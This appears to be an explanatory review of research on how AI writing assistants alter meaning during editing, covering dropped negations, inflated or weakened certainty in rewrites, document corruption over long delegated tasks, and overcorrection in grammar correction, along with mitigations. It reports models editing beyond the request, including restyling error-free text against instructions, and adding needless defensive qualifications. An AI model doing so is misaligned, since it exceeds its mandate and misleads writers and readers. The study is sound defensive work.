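Readers can pick up changes that a classifier misses. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political proposals such as compulsory vaccination. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version, which the writers could correct. More than 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing which ones involved AI.

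Some models were given the writer's whole paragraph and asked to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing its length. On 20 scales from 0 to 100, covering things like clarity, confidence and political stance, the results differed from the writer's own version by an average of 6.0 points for "improve" and 4.8 for "rewrite", compared with 10.2 when the model worked from bullet points. Starting from a finished paragraph therefore roughly halved the distortion. "Improve" led to slightly more distortion than "rewrite", though it might sound like the gentler request.

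These averages mix wanted and unwanted changes. Most writers would be pleased to seem clearer, but not to seem more extreme. Across all types of input, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on average. In a follow-up study that used bullet points, Röttger and colleagues told the model to preserve the writer's stance. Writers seemed 6.2 points more extreme with that instruction and 7.4 points more extreme without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

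An AI version that differs from the writer's own paragraph may still match what the writer thinks. The writers preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words. Some people may have written a weaker or vaguer paragraph than they intended. Others may have liked the confident version and adopted it. Nobody can tell which happened from the ratings, or by checking an edit without asking the author.

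### Long chains of heavy edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested models on harder work and found a much larger figure. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, they report that the best models they tested corrupted about 25 percent of a document's content by the end of a long series of tasks. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction and music notation.

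Each test uses a task that can be undone. In one, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original exactly. Software written for each field compares the two versions, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms doesn't. The full test consists of ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

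| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

The 25 percent figure is the average loss for these three models after 20 interactions. After a single round trip, they lost between 3 and 6 percent.

These tasks go beyond light editing, because splitting, converting and merging files requires a model to reorganise everything. Laban and colleagues found that such restructuring caused more damage than local changes to the text. The models also had to work with thousands of words of irrelevant documents alongside the file. The score measures lost and altered content of every kind, so a 25 percent loss does not mean that a quarter of the statements became false. The test is useful here mainly as an extreme case for comparison, since a single grammar check should do far less damage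 than 20 rounds of reorganisation.

The pattern of errors is more relevant to light editing than the total. Most round trips were nearly perfect, and about 80 percent of the total loss came from occasional failures that each lost at least 10 points at once. In the strongest models, most of the damage was altered rather than missing content. Altered content is harder to spot because the document still looks complete. If light edits fail in a similar way, a writer who checks a few and finds no problems still knows little about whether the next one will change the meaning.

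GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Giving models tools to edit files directly did not help. With a basic set of tools, GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3, although the researchers note that a better-designed system might do well.

These scores are likely to become outdated quickly. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 with GPT 4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, which was released 16 months later, and newer models would probably lose less.

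### The natural rate of inversion

No published study counts how many negations a model drops or adds per sentence when it proofreads ordinary text. Nobody has therefore measured how often light edits completely reverse the meaning of such text, either for the models in these studies or for newer ones. A few figures give a rough idea of the range.

Three models edited the grammar of 86 essays, with and without expert comments, which makes 516 edited essays if every run succeeded. The self-driving-car reversal means that at least one of these, or about 0.2 percent, contained a reversal of meaning. The true share could be much higher, because Abdulhai and colleagues printed selected examples and did not report checking every sentence. The share also depends on whether essays or sentences are counted. If each essay had 30 sentences, one reversal would be one in about 15,000 sentences.

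On average, gpt-5.6-luna reversed the position taken in 4.7 percent of posts. A plain grammar edit by the same model would presumably reverse far fewer, because these posts were short, often sarcastic and about subjects on which models lean one way, and the prompts invited substantial changes.

Studies of heavier rewriting find many changes of meaning but do not separate inversions from milder changes. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers compared claims with AI rewrites. They found a change of meaning in 18 percent of their 391 judgments, with individual rates from 4.7 to 32.7 percent. They did not all see the same claims, but a sevenfold range suggests that they also had different standards.

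Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to reword passages while keeping every factual claim and qualification. Each passage contained one change of meaning, planted to test whether other models would catch it. In a review of 24 of the rewrites, 20 showed a possible shift in meaning beyond the planted one. The model had to reword every sentence except the one with the planted change, so this result is close to a worst case for a single edit.

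Translation offers some evidence of how often models keep a negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tested four small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on sets of 100 negative sentences. The models kept the negation in 93 to 100 sentences for English, Vietnamese and French, and in 88 to 95 for Chinese. The software that counted these looked for negation words, so it may have missed negations expressed in other ways. Larger models editing within one language should do better, since they can copy the "not" from the source.

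Reversals also seem to be a minority of serious translation errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined AI translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language, focusing on passages where they differed most from human translations. The major errors by the model Grok 4.3 included 48 omissions and 13 errors of negation or polarity. Because the researchers selected suspicious passages, these counts show the mix of errors but not how often errors occur in typical translations.

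These figures are consistent with a rate of one inverted sentence in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A 300-sentence report would contain about three inversions at the higher rate, while only about 3 percent of such reports would contain one at the lower rate.

Measuring the rate would require people to compare each changed sentence with its source across a large sample of real editing requests. Kaliutau similarly calls for sampling from the editing systems that people actually use. If one sentence in a thousand were inverted, 10,000 sentences would contain about ten inversions. If annotators found exactly ten and missed none, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5 to 18 per 10,000.

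## How often rewriting changes the certainty of a claim

Researchers have better figures for changes of certainty than for inversions. Belem and colleagues use the term "certainty distortion" for a change of certainty in a rewrite that was meant to keep the meaning. They found such distortions in about half of the scientific findings that five language models paraphrased, though many were slight.

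### Measuring a difference in certainty

Belem and colleagues start from an imaginary function, s, that gives any text a certainty score from 0 to 1. For a source x and its rewrite y, the certainty difference is:

δ(x, y) = s(y) − s(x)

The difference is positive if the rewrite sounds more certain, as when "The drug may help" becomes "The drug helps". The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a difference in either direction:

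CD = (number of pairs where δ ≠ 0) / (number of pairs)

If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources and 20 sound less certain, the distortion rate is 50 percent, and the ratio of increases to decreases is 1.5. Small and large changes count equally toward the rate.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to compare the certainty of each source and its rewrite. The two were labelled "Text A" and "Text B", with nothing to show which was the source, and the model chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, because a model may favour a text for its position. When both runs picked the same text but differed in how clearly, they kept the weaker answer. The two runs conflicted for 7 to 13 percent of the scientific paraphrases, depending on which model had written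 them. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then arbitrated, but about a third of the conflicts remained unresolved.

Showing both texts together was important. When GPT-5.4 nano scored each sentence separately in an earlier trial, it often gave the same score to two sentences that differed by a word such as "strongly" or "potentially".

The sources were 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences for sounding uncertain and half for sounding certain, so the sample is more hedged than ordinary reports. Five models rewrote the source sentences: GPT-5.4 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

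### Paraphrases compared with heavier rewrites

Paraphrasing is the task closest to light editing. The models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64 percent of the scientific findings they paraphrased, and of about 24 to 38 percent of the radiology sentences. When the prompt asked for a sentence that a *New York Times* journalist might publish, the range for scientific findings was higher, at 44 to 75 percent. The lowest rate for any model was 12.5 percent, for simplifying radiology sentences.

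Some changes in certainty are obvious. One source said that the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" significant in decisions about antibiotics. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased this to say that they heavily influence such decisions. Another source said that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time, which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed to "is strongest".

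Even the paraphrase results probably overstate how often a light edit would change certainty. The prompt for scientific findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, whereas a grammar edit should copy nearly all of them, including hedges. The prompt for radiology sentences had no such rule, which may partly explain the lower rates there. Belem and colleagues also suggest that models may have been trained on similar scientific claims and reuse the familiar wording, but have no prior knowledge of a particular patient's lungs.

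The researchers also had the models paraphrase or summarise 500 complete academic abstracts from 2020, and compared certainty claim by claim. The distortion rate fell to between 15 and 25 percent, but increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. When the models paraphrased or simplified complete radiology findings, the rate was only 2 to 5 percent. Most sentences in those reports are confident descriptions, which leave less to distort. These results are more tentative than those for single sentences, because the judge had to match the claims in the two texts before comparing them, and no independent annotators checked how well it did this.

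### Which way certainty moves

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On scientific findings, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B did both about equally often. On radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

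The imbalance was mostly in the news rewrites, where the models on average raised certainty in 39.7 percent of cases and lowered it in about 25 percent. When they paraphrased scientific findings, they raised it in 26.7 percent and lowered it in about 24 percent. A writer who asks for such a paraphrase therefore has nearly as much reason to look for added hedges as for missing ones.

Larger models still changed the certainty of claims, but they differed in whether they more often raised or lowered it. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which the largest model tested from each of three companies changed the certainty.

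| Model | Science news: more certain | Science news: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4 made scientific findings less certain twice as often as it made them more certain, even though the prompt asked for journalism. gpt-5-mini also made a claim less certain when it changed "will be" to "are likely to be" in the student essay. On radiology sentences, however, nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors made the claim more certain. Someone who learns which way a model errs on one kind of document could therefore be wrong about another kind.

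The certainty of the source also matters. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the most tentative scientific findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the most confident ones. Some of the increases are to be expected, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative, but the most confident findings had just as little room to become more confident. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already confident, for instance by changing "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

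### What happens over several rounds

People often ask for more than one revision. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, for up to five rounds. They compared every version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first round of rewriting, but in radiology sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. The share that had become less certain hardly changed, and stayed below 15 percent for every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

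In one example, the source said that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (small collections of fluid around the lungs). A later version said they "may be present", and the next said they "are present". Many readers would accept the slight change from "could" to "may", and the change from "may be" to "are" removes only one hedge. Someone who compared each version only with the one before would miss the full change from "could be" to "are".

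A lost hedge is also hard to recover, because once the effusions are described as present, the model's input contains no sign that the radiologist was unsure. The radiology sentences had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so more could be lost. Belem and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the continued growth, but they did not test it separately.

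### What low human agreement does to these rates

To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 129 adults in the United States, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Each person rated 20 of 240 pairs of texts on the judge's five-point scale, an average of about 11 ratings per pair. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than expected by chance.

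People's agreement with one another was low, at 0.25. The judge agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another, which is not a demanding standard when agreement is that low. It also tracked the group's average opinion better than older classifiers did, which is stronger evidence because averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual ratings. If we take 0.25 as the reliability of one person's rating, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of 11 ratings at about 0.79. The average reader's impression can therefore be fairly stable even though any two readers often disagree.

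Random errors by the judge affect the total rate more than the direction. They raise the total because it counts every difference. They should fall about equally in both directions, which would make a tendency toward more certainty look smaller than it is. That reasoning fails if the judge itself is biased in one direction, and there is some sign that it is. In a test on 100 pairs written to be equally certain, an early version of the judge consistently rated the rewrite more certain in nine cases and less certain in four, and gave conflicting answers in 25.

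The same version recognised 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. If we roughly correct for a false alarm rate of 13 percent and an average detection rate of 95 percent, a measured rate of 51 percent would become about 46 percent, and a measured rate of 24 percent would become about 13 percent. This correction is only an illustration, because the deliberate changes were probably easier to notice than natural ones and some of the "equal" pairs may have differed. It does suggest that the lower rates for radiology are less reliable than the higher rates.

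The choice of threshold matters even more. When Belem and colleagues counted only the "clearly" answers, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75 percent to 4–16 percent. Four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. For someone checking a report, the stricter figure is probably more useful because it leaves out differences that careful readers could reasonably disagree about.

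A different measuring tool, a classifier trained on people's certainty ratings, also gave lower rates. It detected a change in certainty in 25 to 36 percent of the scientific paraphrases and 6 to 13 percent of the radiology paraphrases. These figures are probably too low, because the classifier often missed increases in certainty in controlled tests.

No study has applied these methods to grammar edits. Suppose that a grammar edit rewords one sentence in ten, and that each reworded sentence has the same 4 to 16 percent chance of a clear change in certainty as in a news rewrite. Then 0.4 to 1.6 percent of all sentences would clearly change, or about one to five in a 300-sentence report. A careful edit might make fewer such changes, since correcting grammar gives less reason to alter a hedge than writing news does.

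### Diagnoses that lose their "possible"

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) looked for specific words of uncertainty in hospital documents instead of asking anyone how certain a text sounds. In these documents, "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan and "pneumonia" to immediate treatment.

One dataset contains 9,184 pairs of a cue and a target, extracted from 1,200 documents that include discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". Each cue belongs to one of five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, or something to check for.

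Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for a patient. Neither task is light editing. For each source pair, the researchers checked whether the target still appeared in the output and, if so, whether its level of certainty was the same. In a "guarded" version of each prompt, they told the model to add nothing and not to make uncertain statements definite.

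| Task and prompt | Target still present (%) | Same level of certainty, where present (%) | Cue missing, where present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient revision, basic | 33–48 | 34–39 | 43–45 |
| Patient revision, guarded | 37–51 | 43–48 | 34–40 |
| Clinical summary, basic | 50–55 | 43–46 | 38–42 |
| Clinical summary, guarded | 59–68 | 56–63 | 24–29 |

Du and colleagues describe a missing cue as a tentative diagnosis turned into a definite one. They conclude that this happened to roughly two in five surviving targets under the basic prompts. Added caution was rare, at about 1 to 2 percent.

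These figures are hard to trust fully because fixed rules produced the labels. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs by hand and found 82 percent correct on average. A bigger problem is that 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs (35 percent) are at the "certainly absent" level, where the cues are negations such as "no evidence of" and "negative for". If a model really dropped the "no" from "no pneumonia", it would reverse the meaning, which is far worse than losing a hedge.

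However, many of these cases may be harmless rewordings. When rewriting a report for a patient, a model might well change "no evidence of pneumonia" to "the scan did not show pneumonia". The list of nine cues for certain absence includes "no" and "denies", but not "not" or "did not". The paper does not explain how the researchers recognised cues in the models' outputs. If they used the same list, software would have found "pneumonia" without a cue and recorded a definite diagnosis, although a patient would understand that the scan did not show the disease. The same error could occur whenever a model replaced a hedge with an everyday phrase, such as "we can't tell yet".

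For Claude Haiku 4.5's revisions under the basic prompt, the shares of kept, missing, strengthened and weakened cues also add up to only 84 percent, which leaves 16 percent unaccounted for. The study is good evidence that wording that conveys uncertainty often disappears from clinical rewrites, but weaker evidence of how many patients would be misled. To estimate that number, someone would have to read a sample of the outputs and check negations and hedges separately.

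### Asking the model to keep the hedges

Belem and colleagues tried to prevent changes in certainty by adding three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for scientific findings: to preserve the meaning of the text, not to hallucinate (add unsupported content), and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text".

With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. Asking for the meaning to be preserved barely reduced the share of paraphrases that became more certain, from 26.7 to 25.8 percent. Adding the instruction about certainty reduced it to 19.4 percent and made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. It therefore helps to mention certainty explicitly, since a general request to keep the meaning may not cover it.

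Although the rewrites strengthened and weakened claims in even balance, about 40 percent still differed in certainty from their sources. Many of those differences were presumably slight. If a model strengthens one claim in a paper and weakens another, both claims are wrong even though the average certainty stays the same.

The guarded prompt in the hospital study had a similar partial effect. It raised the share of cues kept at the same level by 7 to 10 percentage points for patient revisions and by 12 to 19 points for summaries, but the highest share was still only 63 percent.

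*Semantic degradation of scientific text in AI editing* (Semiletova, 2026) examines something closer to an ordinary edit, comparing a passage by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky with three versions edited by DeepSeek. The edits made the tone more categorical and weakened the uncertainty, even when DeepSeek was explicitly told to preserve the meaning. The study is a close reading of one dense passage, so it shows that the problem can occur in editing but not how often.

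A general request for accuracy may even make a chatbot less accurate. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked whether chatbots' summaries of scientific papers drew broader conclusions than the papers supported. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, the chatbots were twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy. Summaries have to leave things out, so the result may not apply to editing, but it is a reason to test a prompt before relying on it.

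A prompt can also make a model add too many qualifications. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT models added more qualifications when asked to check claims, and still more when the request mentioned reviewers' concerns. Many of the additions told a careful reader nothing new. Someone who wants a light edit should therefore ask the model to keep existing hedges rather than to be cautious.

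### Whether people do the same

People also change the certainty of claims when they rewrite them. Research cited by Belem and colleagues documents these changes when findings pass from scientific papers to press releases and news stories. Journalists often remove hedges to make a story more striking.

Belem and colleagues' judge detected a change of certainty in 23.9 percent of news sentences that journalists had written about the same kind of findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent of the models' news rewrites. The comparison probably favors the journalists, because the dataset included only news sentences that people had rated as close matches to the original finding, which would exclude many of the worst exaggerations. The journalists also had whole articles to explain a finding, while the models had one sentence.

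The study of summaries compared chatbots with human experts more directly. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* reports that, across 4,900 summaries, the chatbots were five times more likely to overgeneralise. The models differed widely, and "up to 73 per cent" of summaries had inaccurate conclusions, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

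These habits may have reached published research. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after language models became widely used, compared how often abstracts contained hedges such as "may" and "suggest". The rate fell by 22.8 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed level. The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI assistance removes caution. They argue that a change in the field's norms would also have increased assertive words, but this argument is not strong, because writers could drop hedges for other reasons, such as a fashion for shorter sentences. The change is also small, about one fewer hedge per 2,300 words.

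Journalists and press officers are a lenient standard for a light edit because their job is to retell a finding for a new audience. None of these studies measured how often copyeditors change the certainty of the claims they edit.

### Why rewriting tends to raise certainty

Shortening probably explains part of the increase in certainty, because hedges take up words and a model that shortens a sentence will tend to lose them. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But for several models, about half of the news rewrites within one word of the source's length were also more certain than the source, so shortening can't be the whole cause.

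Randomness in word choice doesn't explain the distortion either. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, but when Belem and colleagues made them always take the most probable one, distortion rose by 9 to 20 percent, and most of the extra changes were increases in certainty. The most probable wording was therefore more confident than the less probable alternatives, and a user can't solve the problem by choosing the setting with the least randomness.

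Models do not seem more likely to strengthen a claim when they agree with it. The researchers asked each model how far it supported or opposed each scientific claim, and compared its answers with the changes it had made. The correlation was close to zero (about −0.1).

Models do seem to recognise at least some hedges. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78 percent of the time. It did very well on definite absence and worst on "possible". They conclude that the model can recognise uncertainty but gives it too little priority when it must also write fluently and briefly. Some of the failures could still come from fine distinctions, such as that between "possible" and "probable", which the model often got wrong even when judging certainty was its only task.

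One plausible explanation is that models learn the habits of each kind of writing from the human texts they train on. Science news drops hedges, so a model that imitates it will too. This would explain why rewriting text as news caused more distortion than paraphrasing. It fits the radiology results less well, because radiologists have well-established ways of expressing doubt and most models weakened those expressions anyway.

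The other possible explanation is that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant rewards confidence. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that sound sure. Peters and Chin-Yee (Stuff, 2025) suggest this as a cause of overgeneralised summaries. Belem and colleagues cite research on question answering in which a preference for confident wording appeared after such training. But GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B also went through this general kind of training, and each weakened claims more often than it strengthened them in at least one task. If the training is responsible, its effect must depend on the details. A direct test would be to have the same model rewrite the same sentences before and after that training, which Belem and colleagues leave to future work.

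## Limiting the edit and listing every change

The first step is to limit the edit to the corrections the text needs, because an assistant can't change the meaning of a sentence it leaves alone. The next is to have software list every difference between the source and the edited text, so that the author can review each one.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces a Wikipedia policy that prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, but lets them ask for basic copyedits to their own writing and adopt some of the suggestions after human review. The policy warns that a model may do more than the editor requested and alter what the passage claims.

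### Minimal corrections and how researchers score them

*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) describes two goals that researchers distinguish in grammar correction. Minimal-edit correction makes only the changes needed to remove errors. Fluency-edit correction makes further changes so that the text reads like a native speaker's. Overcorrection happens when a system that should only fix errors also changes correct wording.

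To score a system, researchers compare its edits with those of human annotators. Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that match a human correction. Recall (R) is the share of the human corrections that the system also made. The usual summary, F0.5, combines the two:

F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

This formula gives more weight to precision because, as Staruch and colleagues note, the standard benchmarks treat a wrong correction as worse than a missed error. Suppose a draft contains ten errors. A cautious assistant makes six edits, all needed, and an eager one makes 20, of which nine are needed.

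| Assistant | Edits | Needed edits | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Eager | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The eager assistant fixes three more errors but scores much lower because of its 11 needless edits. Without them, it would score 0.98.

The score does not measure how much a needless edit changes the meaning. One needless edit would lower the cautious assistant's score from 0.88 to 0.79, whether it replaced "big" with "large" or deleted a "not".

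The score also counts every human correction as right. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) reprints a training example in which Alison puts on her coat and goes to "his parents house". The human correction changes "his" to "her". If Alison was visiting her husband's parents, that correction changed the claim, but a system would still gain credit for making the same edit.

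### How much language models overcorrect

Park, Do and Lee (2025) report in *Leveraging What's Overfixed* that language models tend to find many errors but also make many needless changes, while smaller models trained only to correct grammar tend to find fewer errors and make fewer needless changes. To increase the needless changes, they told GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can" and deleted a request to keep the sentence structure. On one benchmark, recall rose from 51.7 to 54.8 percent but precision fell from 52.8 to 48.2 percent. A writer who asks for a very thorough proofread may also get more errors corrected but more needless changes.

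Overcorrection is easiest to see in text without errors. In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four large models error-free paragraphs of professional Chinese. With a simple prompt, the models made 0.33 to 0.46 edits per 100 characters, or about two per average paragraph. The models often revised style even when told not to, and gave explanations such as "more formal".

When Kai and colleagues added a second pass, in which the models checked facts with a search tool after correcting the language, the rate of edits to error-free text rose to between 0.52 and 1.15 per 100 characters. They attribute this partly to the cleaner text, since a model with few errors left to correct tends to make other changes. Running a finished document through an assistant again as a precaution may therefore add risk.

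### Instructions, training and batching

Karpo and Chernodub compared a plain request to fix all errors with a stricter prompt that asked for the smallest possible edits, banned paraphrasing and told the model to return correct sentences unchanged. The stricter prompt raised F0.5, a score that weights precision more than recall, by 1.1 to 10.9 points on a 100-point scale for six of the seven models. It also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points, so the models left more errors uncorrected.

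The best result came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adding examples, submitting several sentences at once and refining the prompt over many trials. The final prompt stated that every unnecessary edit is a mistake. On the BEA-2019 test, a standard benchmark of English essays, precision (the share of edits that match a human correction) rose from about 53 percent with the plain prompt to 82 percent. Some of the remaining edits were presumably valid alternatives.

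Some of the prompts also listed 25 permitted types of correction, but the list helped only two of the models. It offers little protection against changes of meaning because it includes modal verbs under verb tense, with "eats" to "can eat" as an example correction, and has no category for negation. A prompt that explicitly names hedges, like the one Belem and colleagues tested, is still worth using alongside the list.

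Similarly, *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that models asked to repair nearly correct code often restructured it, and that telling them to preserve the original helped.

Another approach is to train the model to leave correct sentences alone. Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. When every example contained an error, precision was 60.7 percent. Including sentences that needed no change raised it to 69.0 percent. They then added each corrected sentence as an example, paired with itself, and precision reached 71.4 percent. Recall fell from 58.8 to 53.4 percent over the three versions.

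Karpo and Chernodub also found that models edit less when they receive several sentences in one request. They tried batches of up to 120 sentences.

| Model | Sentences per request | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 69.8 | 39.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 120 | 69.0 | 38.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 57.5 |
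| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 63.0 | 45.2 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 120 | 64.9 | 37.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 55.1 | 32.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 63.8 | 24.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 120 | 65.9 | 11.4 | 33.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro left 33.8 percent of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 50.5 percent when it received them in batches of 120. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 43.8 to 80.7 percent, but in batches of 120 it made only about one in nine of the needed corrections. For the three strongest models, batches of 15 gave about the best balance, though the gain over single sentences was modest.

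Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a longer input leaves the model less attention for each word, so it mainly corrects obvious errors, but they did not test this explanation. They also ran each setting only once. Their inputs were unrelated sentences in random order, so the effect may differ for a page of connected prose.

### Voting on each edit

Any single output may contain needless edits, but different outputs often contain different ones. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, use this to filter them:

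1. One model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Software compares each version with the source and extracts the edits.
3. It counts how many of the eight versions contain each edit.
4. It applies to the source only the edits that reach a chosen threshold.

The method relies on the assumption that a real error can be fixed in few ways but a correct sentence can be polished in many, so needed corrections recur more often across outputs. In one example, a single output corrected "start" to "starts" in "when the semester start", but it also contracted "can not", changed "travelling" to the American spelling and added irrelevant text at the end. With a threshold of seven votes, only the correction to "starts" remained.

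The table compares voting with a single output in which the model always chose the most probable token. CWEB-G contains website text with few errors, so it is closer to a competent writer's draft than the essays in BEA-2019 are.

| Model | Text | Precision (%), single → voting | Recall (%), single → voting | F0.5, single → voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CWEB-G | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
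| Gemma 2 9B | CWEB-G | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | CWEB-G | 36.0 → 42.0 | 53.5 → 46.8 | 38.5 → 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | BEA-2019 | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 | 56.3 → 68.7 |

Voting helps most when a text needs few corrections. On a German benchmark whose sentences need many corrections each, voting lowered the F0.5 score of all three models tested. Voting over eight versions also requires generating eight times as much text, though Goto and colleagues found little benefit from using more than eight.

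Agreement between versions doesn't prove that an edit is right. For CWEB-G, an edit needed all eight votes, yet only about 40 percent of the unanimous edits matched a human correction. A consistent bias in a model will appear in every version. Belem and colleagues found that models' most probable wording tended to sound more certain than the alternatives, so an edit that removes a hedge could easily win the vote.

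Voting on separate edits could create an error that none of the versions contained. The student claimed that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh" the cons. Suppose seven of eight versions reorder this correctly, four as "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits" and three as "the drawbacks clearly outweigh the benefits". Each noun change gets seven votes. Deleting "do not" gets four votes and replacing it with "clearly" gets three, because the software counts these as different edits. With a threshold of six, the nouns change places but "do not" stays. The result is "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", the same reversal as in the student's essay.

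Grouping edits that depend on one another before counting them could prevent this. *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (Xiao, Wang and Lan, 2026) groups edits this way, but to rank them by importance. It would group the parts of "not only ... but also", for example.

### Needless edits and changed claims

A needless edit can leave the meaning intact, as when a grammar check replaces "big" with "large". Overcorrection rates therefore measure how often a model risks changing the meaning. Fewer edits should mean fewer changed claims, unless the remaining edits are unusually risky.

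Ranking edits by how much the grammar needs them does not identify the risky ones. Xiao and colleagues score an edit by how much less fluent the corrected sentence becomes without it. A deleted "not" would probably get a low score, because the sentence reads equally well with or without the word. A writer who skipped the low-scoring edits would miss it.

A model may change much more of a text than a human editor with the same goal. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) used four prompts to collect 800 GPT-4 rewrites of 200 passages that Wikipedia editors had already revised to remove biased language. GPT-4 added or removed an average of 13.88 words per passage, not counting very common words, compared with 3.79 for the human editors. The human editors mostly deleted words, but GPT-4 added more than it removed. In one case, the human editor deleted only the word "unfortunately",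 while GPT-4 made many other changes as well.

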